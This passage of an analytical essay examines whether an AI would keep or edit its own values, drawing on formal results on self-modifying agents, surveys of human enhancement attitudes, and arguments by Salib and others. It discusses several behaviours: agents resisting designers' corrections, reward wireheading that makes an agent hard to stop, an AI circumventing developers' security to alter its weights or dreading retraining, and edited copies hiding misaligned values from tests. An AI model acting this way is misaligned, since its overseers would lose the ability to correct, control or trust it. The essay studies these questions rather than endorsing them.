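utility modification: aₜ = (wₜ, uₜ₊₁)

The agent's action at step t has two parts. The first, wₜ, is what it does in the outside world, and the second is the policy π or the utility function u that it will use at the next step. An agent that chooses πₜ₊₁ = πₜ, or uₜ₊₁ = uₜ, leaves itself unchanged. A new utility function changes behaviour indirectly, because later versions of the agent will choose the actions that best serve that function.

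The definition includes accidents. A Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer changes its future policy, just as a humanoid robot does when it plugs into a terminal to patch its own code.

Ordinary learning, on the other hand, doesn't count as self-modification. Standard algorithms such as Q-learning keep revising which action to take in which situation, but the whole procedure, including the revisions, is one fixed rule that maps histories to actions. The warehouse robot that came to value an empty aisle was following the same policy throughout. This fits the distinction between changing one's mind and rewriting oneself, but it also means that a theorem about self-modification can't rule out motivation drift.

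Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent can make any modification at any step. Real agents have far less freedom, but if an agent with unlimited freedom would leave its goals alone, a more limited one should too. They also assume that the agent's utility function and its beliefs about the world ignore modifications themselves, so the agent gets no penalty just for editing itself. They see this as an advantage because some edits are useful, such as those that produce the same behaviour with less computation, and it would be hard to write a penalty that spared only the useful ones.

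### Three agents and one tempting edit

Suppose an AI plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. Its reward, between 0 and 1, depends on whether its move was legal and whether either side has just won. The AI then finds a bug that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it uses the command depends on how it calculates the value of an action. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways of doing this.

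A hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have by then. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but overlooks how editing itself will affect its later choices. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it foresees that effect.

In the formulas below, h₁ is the history after one step, h₂ the history after two, and so on. E_old is the expected value if the agent's present policy keeps choosing its actions, and E_new is the expected value if any policy it switches to takes over. The last two columns show a made-up example with γ at 0.9. Playing properly earns an average of 0.6 per step. After the edit, the agent would play carelessly and earn 0.1 per step by its old standards. It can make the edit and a normal first move in the same step.

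| Agent | Value of an action at step 1 | Playing on | Making the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E_old[u₂(h₁) + γu₃(h₂) + γ²u₄(h₃) + …] | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | E_old[u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …] | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | E_new[u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …] | 6 | 1.5 |

Theorem 14 in the paper shows that it is optimal for a hedonistic agent always to replace its utility function with one that returns 1 every time. Every future step then gets the highest possible score, so the total reaches its maximum of 1/(1 − γ). The result also holds if the agent foresees how it will behave afterwards. After the edit, the agent no longer cares about chess. In the worst case it cares only about surviving to enjoy its perfect scores, and could be hard to stop. In a milder case it doesn't mind whether anyone switches it off.

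According to Theorem 15, an ignorant agent assigns the same value to any two policies that act the same way in the outside world, even if they make different edits to the agent. This is because its utility function and beliefs take no account of edits, and it assumes that its present policy will stay in charge. It has no incentive to modify itself, but no reason to avoid it either, and could wreck its own circuits without expecting any loss. Designers can easily build such an agent by accident if they treat it as separate from the world and assume that its actions can never change the agent itself.

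Theorem 16 is the formal version of goal preservation. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy π₁, then at every later step the policy in charge, πₜ, chooses an action as good as the one π₁ would have chosen:

Q(h, πₜ(h)) = Q(h, π₁(h))

Q is the expected value, by the original utility function, of taking an action after history h. For the proof, suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a new policy that would do worse than π₁ after some possible percept. The agent gives every percept some probability, so it expects a loss as measured by its original utility function. Keeping π₁ would have a higher value, so an optimal agent can't choose the new policy. The same reasoning applies at every later step.

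A realistic agent can still edit itself, but only into something that does equally well by its original standards. In 2012, Hibbard proved a weaker result, that such an agent has at least one optimal policy that makes no modifications. The same is true of an ignorant agent, but it also has optimal policies that ruin it. Theorem 16 applies to every optimal policy, but only in situations the agent actually reaches, so a later policy might behave badly in a situation that never comes up.

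The theorem also doesn't rule out other ways of cheating. The chess AI could hack the chessboard program to report wins that never happened, which would change the AI's percepts but not its utility function. Omohundro describes a robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If its goal is to make the number in the register as large as possible, it can increase the number without playing. An agent that preserves its goals also keeps any mistakes in them, and will resist designers who try to correct them.

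### Whether rationality requires it

Everitt and colleagues admit that it is "nearly tautological" that realistic agents do well, since the realistic value of a policy is how well it is expected to do by the original utility function. Why an agent should judge the future by its present goals is less obvious. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality, taking the means to one's ends, doesn't require an agent to keep its goals.

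One of their examples is Ronya, who has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it. On Monday night she gives up this goal. On Tuesday a friend offers her cake and she declines. She had no chance to eat cake on Monday night, and by Tuesday she no longer had the goal, so she never failed to pursue a goal she had at the time.

A critic in an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* replies by simplifying another of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal and never finish. The critic argues that she is irrational if she decides not to press it, because at that moment she still wants a blue wall, and keeping the goal is a necessary means to getting one.

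The reply is convincing for goals like Marian's, because the wall will be either blue or not, regardless of what she wants by then. It is weaker for goals that matter only while someone has them. If a person likes to have dessert when they feel like it, they lose nothing if they stop wanting it. Ronya's goal could be of either kind. One commenter reworded it as a wish to minimise the number of times she turns down cake, which made it the kind she should protect.

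In the same discussion, one of the paper's authors agreed that AIs may well end up with preferences that lead them to protect their goals, for instance because people have such preferences and build AIs in similar ways, but said that rationality alone doesn't guarantee this. That seems right, and it fits the formal results, in which a hedonistic agent is an excellent optimiser but abandons its goal at the first opportunity. Goal preservation depends on how an agent evaluates the future, so knowing that an AGI is highly intelligent isn't enough to predict whether it will keep its goals.

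### Agents that make small mistakes

Theorem 16 is about an agent that always finds the best action, which no real agent could do in a complicated world. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents that fall slightly short. They define an ε-optimiser as an agent whose expected discounted utility is at most ε below the best possible. Suppose an agent's initial policy meets this standard and the agent can modify itself. By step t, it may expect to do worse than if its original policy took over again, by as much as

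min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

This counts utility from step t onwards, without discounting it for the steps that have already passed. Viewed from step 1, a loss of δ that begins at step t counts for only γᵗ⁻¹δ. The agent's total loss viewed from step 1 is at most ε, so γᵗ⁻¹δ ≤ ε, and δ can be as large as ε/γᵗ⁻¹. The other limit, 1/(1 − γ), applies because an agent cannot lose more than the total utility available. When ε is 0, the loss is also 0, which gives Theorem 16 again, though Tětek and colleagues point out that the equality holds with probability 1 rather than in every conceivable case.

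With ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.9, the bound grows about tenfold every 22 steps:

| Step | Largest expected loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 1.03 |
| 66 | 9.42 |
| 67 | 10 (everything) |

Tětek and colleagues describe an agent that comes close to this bound. It has a long series of policies, each of which picks the next one as its successor. With these numbers, the first 66 policies do the right thing and all the later ones do the wrong thing. At step 1, the agent discounts the coming failure so heavily that it lowers its discounted total by less than 0.01 out of a possible 10, but from step 67 on the agent gets nothing.

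The first policy in the series is nearly optimal in any situation, because failure is always 66 steps away when the agent starts using it. But it makes the agent switch to a policy for which failure is only 65 steps away. An agent that couldn't modify itself would have to keep using the first policy, and would never be more than 0.01 below the best.

An agent that cares less about the future can deteriorate sooner. If γ is 0.99, the ceiling is 100, and the bound doesn't reach it until step 918. Designers may care a great deal about what an agent with γ at 0.9 is doing at step 67, even though the agent hardly cares about that step and so arguably isn't making a mistake. They may discount the future only because long-range planning takes too much computation.

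Errors in an agent's utility function or beliefs don't build up in this way. Suppose an agent optimises perfectly, but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step. It may overrate its chosen policy and underrate the best one by 0.01 each, so it loses at most 0.02 per step, or 2ε/(1 − γ) = 0.2 in total, at any time. This limit starts out higher than the imperfect optimiser's, which passes it at step 30. If the agent's beliefs are wrong instead, and the probabilities it predicts are never off by more than 0.01, it can lose at most about 1.65. In both cases the loss stays limited because the agent's judgement is always nearly right and it never chooses a successor that it considers worse.

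These figures are for the worst case. No agent that satisfies the assumptions can expect to lose more, and at least one would lose nearly that much, but a typical agent might lose far less. Tětek and colleagues show that near-perfect choices at the start can't guarantee good behaviour later if the agent can modify itself, but they don't claim that every such agent would deteriorate exponentially. Their example is an agent with a failure scheduled for the moment when it can no longer notice the loss, and an agent with scattered, random mistakes might never end up like that. They also assume that nobody can step in to correct the agent.

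The bound also applies to the average loss over everything that might happen. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.001, and the agent prepares to fail completely from the second step if it occurs. The agent would lose 9 in that case but only 0.009 on average, so it would still count as a 0.01-optimiser.

An agent would presumably be more cautious about editing itself if it knew that it made mistakes. Tětek and colleagues suggest studying this, but they note that in their model the agent's reasoning about its own errors would contain the same errors. Designers would have to make the agent cautious in some other way, such as by having it refuse any edit that brings only a small gain.

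An agent can also go wrong by considering only an edit's immediate benefit, even if it demands proof of that benefit. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) models an agent that makes an edit only when it can prove that the edit will immediately increase its utility. Even if the proof is correct, the edit may damage the agent's ability to learn. For example, an edit that makes the agent more flexible might help it more closely fit the evidence it already has, but leave it unable to learn reliably from a limited amount of new evidence. A realistic agent would take this damage into account because it evaluates the whole future, but it would first have to predict how well it would learn after the edit.

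### How real minds might judge an edit

Herd and colleagues accept the logic of judging an edit by present goals but doubt that it would protect an agent in practice. An efficient agent would save computation by letting past rewards guide much of its thinking, and they suspect that the same shortcut makes people vulnerable.

They imagine someone who is offered an implant that produces constant ecstasy. It pauses long enough each day for its owner to meet their physical needs, and it has none of the drawbacks of ordinary drugs. A person who wanted the most future reward would accept, as a hedonistic agent would. A person who judged the offer by their present goals would refuse, because they would stop caring about those goals. But people have enjoyed new pleasures before, so a new and easy one appeals to them even when they predict its effects accurately. Their present values then favour the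 implant. This wouldn't contradict Theorem 16, since an agent has no reason to refuse an edit that is good according to its original utility function.

Byrnes is more confident that a brain-like AGI would refuse such an edit. On this account, the agent thinks of something, its learned values make the thought more or less appealing, and it pursues the thoughts that appeal to it most. A plan to edit itself is another such thought, so the agent judges it by its present values too. Byrnes gives the example of a person who loves the moon and wouldn't alter their own mind to believe that the moon was a paper circle on their ceiling. They might be perfectly happy afterwards, but the plan does nothing for the real moon, which is what they care about now.

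According to Byrnes, even an agent that learned its values from reward can leave its goals alone when it knows that an edit would bring it more reward. Byrnes has never taken cocaine and is sure that it would cause intense feelings, but finds the idea of taking it mostly neutral. The brain updates its values strongly after direct experience and hardly at all after reading about someone else's. Everitt and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning tends to produce hedonistic agents, but if Byrnes is right, it doesn't have to, because an agent can predict a large reward without being attracted to it.

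But people who do try cocaine can become addicted. An AI that came across a rewarding edit by accident, or tested one for a minute, might want it from then on. An agent also doesn't think of most of the consequences of a plan. An AI might like the idea of tidying up its learning code without considering how the new code would change its goals. It would then be judging the edit by its present values, like a realistic agent, but missing the consequences, like an ignorant one.

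An agent's present values can also lead it to protect a misunderstanding. Someone who believed that the moon was a paper circle would defend the paper and see little to gain from learning the truth. Byrnes expects an agent to resist changes mainly to its desires about the distant future. Other desires, such as a wish to be virtuous, may not lead to the same resistance. Most people don't mind their desires changing over the years, within limits, though nobody wants to be brainwashed.

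Both arguments rely heavily on how people behave, but people turn down drugs that they expect to enjoy and also become addicted. Herd and colleagues propose a hybrid in which the agent makes a full prediction before any serious action. This would bring their view close to Byrnes's, but it works only if the agent can tell which actions are serious. A change to its reward function would be easy to recognise as serious, whereas a small change to the code that selects its training data might look like routine maintenance.

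### What the theorems leave open

The theorems don't show whether an AI would change its mind before rewriting itself. In the model, every edit is available from the first step and uses no resources, so an agent has no reason to try anything less drastic first. The agent learns under whatever policy it has at the time, and the model doesn't require learning to come before or after an edit.

Under Theorem 16, a realistic agent will make any edit that improves its expected results even slightly, and may make one that leaves them unchanged. It needs no special reluctance to reject nearly all changes to its values, because they would lead to worse results by its present standards. An edit that doubled its speed would usually pass the same test easily. The formal results therefore support the claim that an AGI would need a very good reason to change its values, but they give no reason to expect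 it to hesitate over new hardware that leaves those values intact.

An AI that cared enough about its present goals, and expected ordinary learning to change them, would have a reason to rewrite itself early, before learning could change its mind. Everitt and colleagues consider an agent whose utility function changes as it learns what to value. If it judges the future by its current function, it will want to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. It might also remove its tendency to explore, since trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers expected utility. Without exploration, though, it could be stuck with a mistaken view of the world.

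## Why a change of mind would usually come first

Outside the formal models, changing oneself takes effort and can go wrong, so people usually begin with whatever is easiest and safest. Someone who keeps losing their temper will probably resolve to be more patient. If that fails, they may start counting to ten or going to bed earlier. Later they might ask a doctor about medication, but hardly anyone would consider brain surgery.

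People don't always follow this order. Many drink coffee every morning without first trying to become alert through mental effort, and some take psychedelic drugs because they hope to change what they want. But the pattern is common, and to judge whether an AI would follow it too, we need to know why people do. An AI would have no reason to copy them if they avoid surgery only because it is painful and dangerous, but it might if they start with mild changes because those are easier to undo.

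### Pills that change who someone is

Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008), in *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, asked young, healthy people whether they would take drugs to improve their social, emotional and cognitive traits. Across four studies, people were much more reluctant to improve traits they considered fundamental to who they were, such as social comfort, than less fundamental ones, such as concentration. According to Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008), participants rated reflexes as the least fundamental trait, followed by rote memory and wakefulness. They rated self-confidence, empathy and kindness as the most fundamental. The concern they mentioned most often was authenticity.

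An AI that resembled people in this respect would upgrade its memory much more readily than its values. But people may have had other reasons to refuse the pills. Commenters on the blog Overcoming Bias suggested that most people already think they are kind enough, or don't like to admit that they aren't. They also pointed out that more kindness isn't always better, whereas few people worry about having too good a memory. This last explanation would also apply to an AI, because it could nearly always use more memory but, by its present standards, would have no reason to care more about any one thing than it does.

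The reluctance also depended on how the researchers described the drug. When an advertising line presented it as enabling a person's fundamental self instead of enhancing it, people became more interested in changing a fundamental trait and no longer preferred to change less fundamental ones. So people would accept a change to a central trait if it seemed to make them more like themselves, and an AI might accept an edit to its values if it saw the edit as a repair.

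Ten years later, Medaglia, Yaden and colleagues (2018), in *Moral attitudes and willingness to induce cognitive enhancement and repair*, asked 894 people about an imaginary brain stimulator that could improve one ability at a time without side effects. About half decided whether to use it on themselves, and the rest decided whether to use it on others. On a five-point scale, people were about 0.17 points less willing to change core traits than peripheral ones in themselves, and about 0.18 points more willing to do so in others. These effects roughly cancelled out, so overall people were as willing to change core traits as peripheral ones. The reluctance that Riis and colleagues found still appeared when people decided for themselves, but it was small.

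The difference between self and others could matter a good deal for an AI. It might refuse an edit to its own values but make the same edit to a copy of itself.

Other surveys have asked which methods people would accept. *Public attitudes towards neurotechnology* (Sattler and Pietralla, 2022) reports two experiments with 1,090 and 1,089 German adults, who preferred external devices to implants and treatment to enhancement. In *A Cross-Sectional Study of Attitudes toward Willingness to Use Enhancement Technologies*, Nakazawa, Mori and colleagues (2022) gave 1,258 people in Japan descriptions of interventions ranging from minimally to highly invasive, and only about 20% were willing to use such technologies. These answers probably reflect a fear of surgery as much as any attachment to the self.

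A US experiment avoided this problem by comparing two non-surgical methods. In *What drives public attitudes towards moral bioenhancement and why it matters*, 293 people read about a 13-year-old bully who was offered a programme to increase empathy, which involved either taking a pill or playing a video game. The researchers also varied whether participants thought about their own child or someone else's. Participants disapproved of the biomedical method but were open to the other. This is the closest match to the claim about AI, since both methods were meant to change the same value. However, the participants were deciding for a child, and people may be more careful with children than with themselves.

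Researchers disagree about how far moral objections explain the reluctance. Riis and colleagues found that people's moral views strongly predicted whether they wanted an enhancement to be legal, but not whether they would take it. *The effect of moral evaluations on the intention to use human augmentation* (Wehrle, Krahnen and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in Germany on brain-computer interfaces, which link a person's brain activity to a machine. Participants' willingness to use such a device varied with the ability it would improve and the purpose of improving it, and their moral judgements fully accounted for this variation.

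Asking people to think about morality has also had inconsistent effects. In a study of 1,328 people, *Moral Framing and Mechanisms Influence Public Willingness to Optimize Cognition* (Haslam, Yaden and Medaglia, 2021) found that it made them less willing to improve other people's cognition, especially by brain stimulation. Sattler and Pietralla found instead that asking about morality first made people more willing to use the devices. If the reluctance is mostly moral, an AI would share it only if it had learned similar norms. A language model might have learned them from human writing, but a brain-like AGI wouldn't necessarily have them.

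### Surgery as a last resort

Doctors follow a more definite order when they treat obsessive-compulsive disorder, which causes unwanted thoughts and a compulsion to repeat certain actions. They begin with psychological therapy, drugs or both. A very few patients may go on to deep brain stimulation, in which a surgeon drills two small holes in the skull, places electrodes in the brain and connects them to a stimulator under the collarbone.

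The US Food and Drug Administration approved brain stimulation for OCD in 2009, for adults who had already tried at least three antidepressants without success. In *Obsessive compulsive disorder*, Medtronic, the device's manufacturer, says patients should have had a diagnosis for at least five years, tried three such drugs and completed or attempted a course of cognitive behavioural therapy. *Neuromodulation techniques in obsessive-compulsive disorder* (2025), a review of newer treatments, also presents brain stimulation as an option for cases that have resisted therapy and drugs.

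Britain is stricter. NICE's official guidance for health services, *Deep brain stimulation for chronic, severe, treatment-resistant obsessive-compulsive disorder in adults* (2021), limits the procedure to research because the evidence on its safety and effectiveness is inadequate. NICE reissued it in January 2026 with the same recommendations.

Few patients reach this stage. MDedge's *What's next for deep brain stimulation in OCD?* reports a study in which researchers judged only 2 of 325 patients to be beyond the help of other treatments. The other 323 had not necessarily recovered, since some may not have tried everything. The figure shows how rarely people exhaust the milder options, but it doesn't measure how well those options work.

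Results for patients who do have the operation are mixed. In a group of 70 described in a conference report from Medicom, 52% had responded after a year, 17% had responded partially and 31% hadn't responded. Side effects included temporary hypomania, a spell of unusually high mood and energy, in 39% of patients. An AI that edited its weights to remove one habit could also cause side effects, because the same weights serve other purposes.

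Some reasons for caution about brain surgery, such as bleeding, infection and seizures, don't apply to software. These rules also come from doctors and regulators, so they don't show what patients would choose for themselves. But they do reflect a concern that an AI might share, which is whether a change can be undone. This matters even in a choice between two brain operations. NICE counts doctors' ability to adjust the stimulation or turn it off as a potential advantage, and it mentions the procedure as a possible alternative to surgery that destroys brain tissue.

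Among treatments short of surgery, patients don't always start with the least intrusive. Some take drugs, which act on the brain's chemistry, before trying therapy, which works through thinking and practice. MDedge notes that relatively few therapists are expert in treating OCD, so a prescription may be much easier to get. This suggests that people choose the easiest and safest option available, which is often but not always the least intrusive.

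### What carries over to an AI

An AI could share the human preference for changing its mind over rewriting itself, even without human feelings about remaining the same AI. Reconsidering a plan takes only some extra computation, since the AI is already running. To change its weights, it would have to decide what to change, collect data or work out an edit, make the change and check the result.

An AI would also have to think before modifying itself directly, because a direct modification is deliberate by definition. Planning the modification can affect whether the AI goes ahead with it, so the order matters even if the claim about it seems trivially true. For example, an AI that is planning to retrain itself because it rushes its work may realise that a checklist would be enough.

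Thinking also needs no special access. An AI can reconsider its aims wherever it runs, but its developers normally control the files that hold its weights. To change the weights, it would need permission or a way around the security. A failed attempt could alert the developers, who might then shut it down or retrain it in a way it didn't want. An AI that hoped to keep its values would have to consider that risk before attempting the edit.

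A conclusion is also usually easier to reverse than an edit. An AI can drop a bad idea if it notices the mistake before acting on it, but restoring old weights discards whatever it has learned since.

Thinking may be just as unpredictable as editing, because a train of thought can end almost anywhere, but it gives an AI more chance to notice a problem as it happens. An AI that reasons its way to a new aim has some reasons it can check before it acts. Those reasons may not be the real cause of its conclusion, but they give it something to examine. After an edit to its weights, it may simply find a proposal more appealing than before, with no argument to inspect.

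Often, thinking will also be enough. People who wish they were more generous can set up a monthly donation. An AI that cares too little about some rule can write itself a reminder, or ask another program to check its work. In both cases the behaviour changes though the motive doesn't, and that may be all that was needed. Thinking won't always work, since some motives may be as hard to reason away as thirst.

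### An AI's own alignment problem

An AI that decided to edit its learned values might also be unable to find them. Salib (2024) points out in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI's learned goals are spread across billions of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret, and argues that the AI would be no better at reading them than its developers are. It would have its own alignment problem, the problem of making a more capable system that wants the right things.

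Salib's example is an AI whose developers reward it for making paper clips. In training it makes them by bending metal, and it comes to value the bending more than the paper clips. This is called goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns to pursue something that went along with reward in training instead of what its developers meant to reward. Suppose the AI now retrains itself with the same reward function to become more capable. The new version may discover that casting metal is faster and come to value casting. It would make more paper clips and so score higher on the reward function, but it would be a disaster by the old version's values. So an AI could fail to pass on its values even if it copied its reward function exactly.

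Researchers have seen a simpler kind of misgeneralisation in practice. Salib describes a game-playing agent that was rewarded for opening chests and needed a key for each one. Keys were scarce during training, so it learned to collect all of them. When the researchers later gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest.

Salib expects misgeneralisation to be the usual outcome for highly capable agents. In any training environment, many goals correlate with the intended one, so an agent will probably earn its first rewards by pursuing one of those, and building on that goal may then be more efficient than starting again. Concrete goals are also easier to plan with. It is much easier, for example, to plan a morning around food than around one's expected number of descendants. Developers also discard systems that openly try to tamper with their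 reward, which removes some of the systems that care about the reward function itself.

An AI that understood all this would have the same reason to fear an improved version of itself as people have to fear AIs more capable than them. The question of whether this would stop AIs from improving themselves comes up in *TruePath's Shortform* and *Does the hardness of AI alignment undermine FOOM* ("FOOM" means runaway self-improvement). *If alignment is hard then so is self improvement*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues confidently that no capable agent would willingly create a more powerful one that might not share its goals, so an AI that can't solve alignment won't improve itself.

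Salib's answer is more qualified and depends on the order in which an AI acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of doing so, and aligning the improved version. An AI that could align its successors from the start would improve itself as soon as it could. An AI that could improve itself but didn't yet see the danger would start, then stop once it saw the danger. Salib thinks it most likely that AIs will recognise the danger first, then learn to improve themselves, and solve alignment last. An AI can hardly solve alignment without first understanding what might go wrong. If the abilities do arrive in that order, AIs at roughly the human level would prefer not to improve themselves until they had solved alignment.

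For learned values, this argument supports both parts of the claim about self-change. An AI that followed the argument would avoid retraining itself without a very good reason, but could still think, take notes and use tools.

The most obvious reply is that people also understand the danger but keep building more capable AIs. Salib suggests that competition between developers may be the cause, and that AIs could cooperate more easily than people to avoid such a race. Even if that is right, an AI might have to deal with people who won't wait. An AI that expected its developers to replace it within months might accept a risk it would otherwise refuse.

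A commenter on the LessWrong post made a different objection. Developers have to work out what values they want and put them into a system, whereas an AI already has its values and only has to avoid disturbing them, which it could do by improving unrelated parts of itself. Someone else asked how it could tell which parts were unrelated if it didn't know where its values were. The answer probably depends on the part. The second commenter seems to be right about changes within a neural network, where the same weights serve many purposes. But an AI can know that adding a calculator is safe without finding its values. Salib's argument may therefore affect how an AI improves itself more than whether it does, with tools and outside code coming first.

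Another commenter doubted that an AI would mind its values changing, because people who become wiser sometimes discard old values and feel they have come closer to the truth. The original poster replied that they would refuse a brain chip that made them smarter if it also made them stop caring about their family. The two views are compatible, because people can reject a loss they foresee while accepting that they will change in ways they can't foresee. An AI that trusted its future judgement would be less afraid of retraining. It might also care little about what later versions of itself want, as a reply to TruePath suggested, or be overconfident about its ability to keep its values.

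### A model of the choice

The following model shows how these considerations fit together. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented.

Suppose an AI has a problem that is worth G to solve. Thinking about the problem uses resources worth c₁ and solves it with probability p₁. An edit uses resources worth c₂ and solves it with probability p₂. With probability q, the edit also damages the AI's values, which is a loss of L by its present standards. If the edit doesn't solve the problem, the AI gives up.

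The expected value of each plan is:

edit at once: p₂G − c₂ − qL

think first, and edit only if that fails: p₁G − c₁ + (1 − p₁)(p₂G − c₂ − qL)

If the edit is worth trying at all, the first expression is positive. Thinking first is then better when

c₁/p₁ < (1 − p₂)G + c₂ + qL

The left side is the cost of thinking divided by its chance of success. The right side is what the AI avoids when thinking solves the problem and makes the edit unnecessary: the chance that the edit would fail, the cost of making it, and the expected damage to its values.

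Suppose a successful change is worth G = 100 to the AI. Thinking uses resources worth c₁ = 1 and has a p₁ = 0.4 chance of working. Editing uses resources worth c₂ = 5, has a p₂ = 0.9 chance of working, and has a q = 0.05 chance of causing a loss of L = 1000. Thinking first is better when c₁/p₁ is less than (1 − p₂)G + c₂ + qL. Here the left side is 2.5 and the right side is 10 + 5 + 50 = 65, so the AI should think first even though the edit is more than twice as likely to work. Thinking first, and editing only if that fails, has an expected value of 60, compared with 35 for editing at once. With the other values unchanged, editing at once would be better only if thinking had less than about a 1.5% chance of working.

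In the model, the AI also needs a strong enough reason to edit itself at all. The edit is worth trying only if p₂G is greater than c₂ + qL, so G, the value of solving the problem, must be more than about 61. If G were 50, the AI would try thinking and, if that failed, leave the problem unsolved. The cost of thinking and its chance of success affect which option comes first, but not this threshold, which depends on the edit's cost, risk and chance of success.

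Thinking has two further effects that the model leaves out. Even when it fails, it may teach the AI something about the problem that could make a later edit safer or more likely to work, which is another reason to try it first. But thinking can also change an AI's values. If it damages them with probability r, c₁ becomes c₁ + rL. With the same numbers, the AI should still think first when r is 0.01, because the left side is then 27.5. If r is above 0.025, it should edit at once. An AI that was very worried about where its reasoning might lead could therefore have grounds to edit itself first.

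### Copies, tests and backups

The main objection to the comparison with people is that software can be copied. Patients can't try an operation on a copy of their brain first, but an AI could edit a copy of itself, test it for a month and delete it if anything seemed wrong. It could also save its old weights and restore them later. Editing might then become so easy and safe that the AI would have no reason to put it off.

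Suppose the AI automates the process, which lowers the cost of an edit from 5 to 0.5, and its tests catch 98% of harmful edits, which lowers the chance of damage from 0.05 to 0.001. The table compares the original example with two versions of this case. In the last column, thinking is also much less likely to work.

| | Costly, risky edit | Cheap, safe edit | Cheap, safe edit and a harder problem |
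|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that thinking works (p₁) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Cost of the edit (c₂) | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of damage to values (q) | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| c₁/p₁ | 2.5 | 2.5 | 20 |
| (1 − p₂)G + c₂ + qL | 65 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Value of editing at once | 35 | 88.5 | 88.5 |
| Value of thinking first | 60 | 92.1 | 88.1 |

Thinking still comes first when it has a 40% chance of working. Below about 8.7%, the AI does better by editing itself at once, though at 5% the advantage is slight.

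Even the result in the middle column is fragile, because it assumes that the AI gives up after a failed edit. If it could go back to thinking instead, thinking would come first only when

c₁/p₁ < (c₂ + qL)/p₂

In the original example, the right side is about 61, so thinking still comes first by a wide margin. With the easy, safe edit, the right side is only about 1.7, which is less than 2.5, so editing first is worth more, at 92.4 compared with 92.1 for thinking first. The difference is so small that the AI might as well choose by habit or convenience.

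When edits are easy and safe, the smallest prize that would justify one falls from about 61 to about 1.7, an even larger effect on how good a reason the AI needs. If an AI really could edit its values at so little risk, it would need hardly any reason to do so, provided the edit served its present goals.

So the objection succeeds if tests can make the risk that small, but it isn't clear that they can. An AI that can't read its own weights can't read a copy's weights either, so it would have to judge the copy's values by its behaviour. The agent that collected keys would have passed any test in which keys were scarce. To catch 98% of harmful edits, an AI would need tests that covered situations it hadn't met, including ones where the copy had more power than the original ever had. A copy that knew about the tests and wanted something different from the original would also have a reason to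 hide this, since the original would delete it if it failed.

Backups have a similar weakness, because the edited version may not notice the damage or want to reverse it. It would be safer to keep the original running and in charge while an edited copy does the work. But if the edit is meant to make the copy more capable, the original may find the copy increasingly hard to supervise. Restoring the old weights also can't undo what the copy has already done in the outside world.

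Salib adds that even an exact copy can be a rival. If an AI wants to bend as much metal as possible itself, its copy will want to do the same, and they will compete for metal. Salib expects such self-centred goals to be common because training usually rewards a system for what it does, not for what others do. Large groups of copies might also behave in ways that none of them intended, as companies and governments do. An AI could reduce these dangers by giving each copy a single task and then deleting the copy, though a copy with self-centred goals might not cooperate.

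Small risks also add up. If each edit has a 0.1% chance of damaging the AI's values, a hundred edits have about a 9.5% chance of doing so at least once, and seven hundred have about a 50% chance. An AI that edited itself whenever editing was slightly better than thinking could soon face a total risk that it would have refused to take all at once.

Copies could help with thinking as well. Ten of them could work on a problem at the same time and compare their conclusions, which would save time. But they would use ten times as much computation, so the chance of success for a given amount of computation might not improve. Copying seems to help editing more than it helps thinking, which weakens the case for thinking first, even if it doesn't overturn it.

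### Edits that the AI doesn't weigh up

An AI can compare editing its values with rethinking them only if it knows that it would be editing them. If it damages its values by accident while tidying up its code, it may not have thought about them at all, so the edit could come before any change of mind. Such accidents are especially likely in an AI that makes many small changes to its own code.

It might also weigh up an edit but get the risk wrong. Suppose, in the harder problem from the table, the AI believes its tests have lowered the chance of damage to 0.001, but the tests missed nearly everything and the real chance is still 0.05. The AI thinks the edit is worth 88.5 and makes it at once. The edit is really worth 39.5, but thinking first would have been worth about 41.5.

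Developers can change an AI's values before it has had a chance to reconsider them. They have access to the weights, keep backups and routinely retrain their systems. They may also want the values to change, so the purpose of an edit could be something the AI would count as a loss. For them, retraining may be easier than persuading the AI, and it will often come first. The first major change to an AI's values may therefore not be one it chose, even if the claim about what an AI would choose to do to itself is correct.

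The distinction is less clear when developers ask an AI to do the work. A commenter on the LessWrong post described an agent whose only goal is to improve a machine-learning system that happens to be its own code. The agent wouldn't need to want to change itself, or even know that the system was its own. If it did know, it might still treat the edit as an ordinary task and leave it to the people who assigned it to consider the risks. Those people might assume that the agent would warn them if the edit threatened its values.

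## Reasons strong enough to edit its own values

An AI has little reason to edit its values if thinking, writing itself a note or using a tool would solve the same problem. The strongest reasons come from problems that milder measures can't solve, such as a need to win another agent's trust or to get rid of an impulse that argument can't change.

### A promise that others can check

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, argue that an AGI might change its goals to influence how other agents treat it. In most such cases, they write, three conditions probably hold: the AGI expects the change to bring better results by its old utility function, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its utility function. An AGI that quickly became far more powerful than everyone else wouldn't need to care how they treated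 it, so it would probably keep its goals.

Miller and colleagues argue that an AGI would sometimes serve its original goals better by changing them than by keeping them and behaving differently. They imagine a villain with a scanner that can read a person's utility function. The villain will shoot the person and destroy everything they value unless they change that function. Behaving differently wouldn't satisfy the villain, because the scanner would show that the function was the same.

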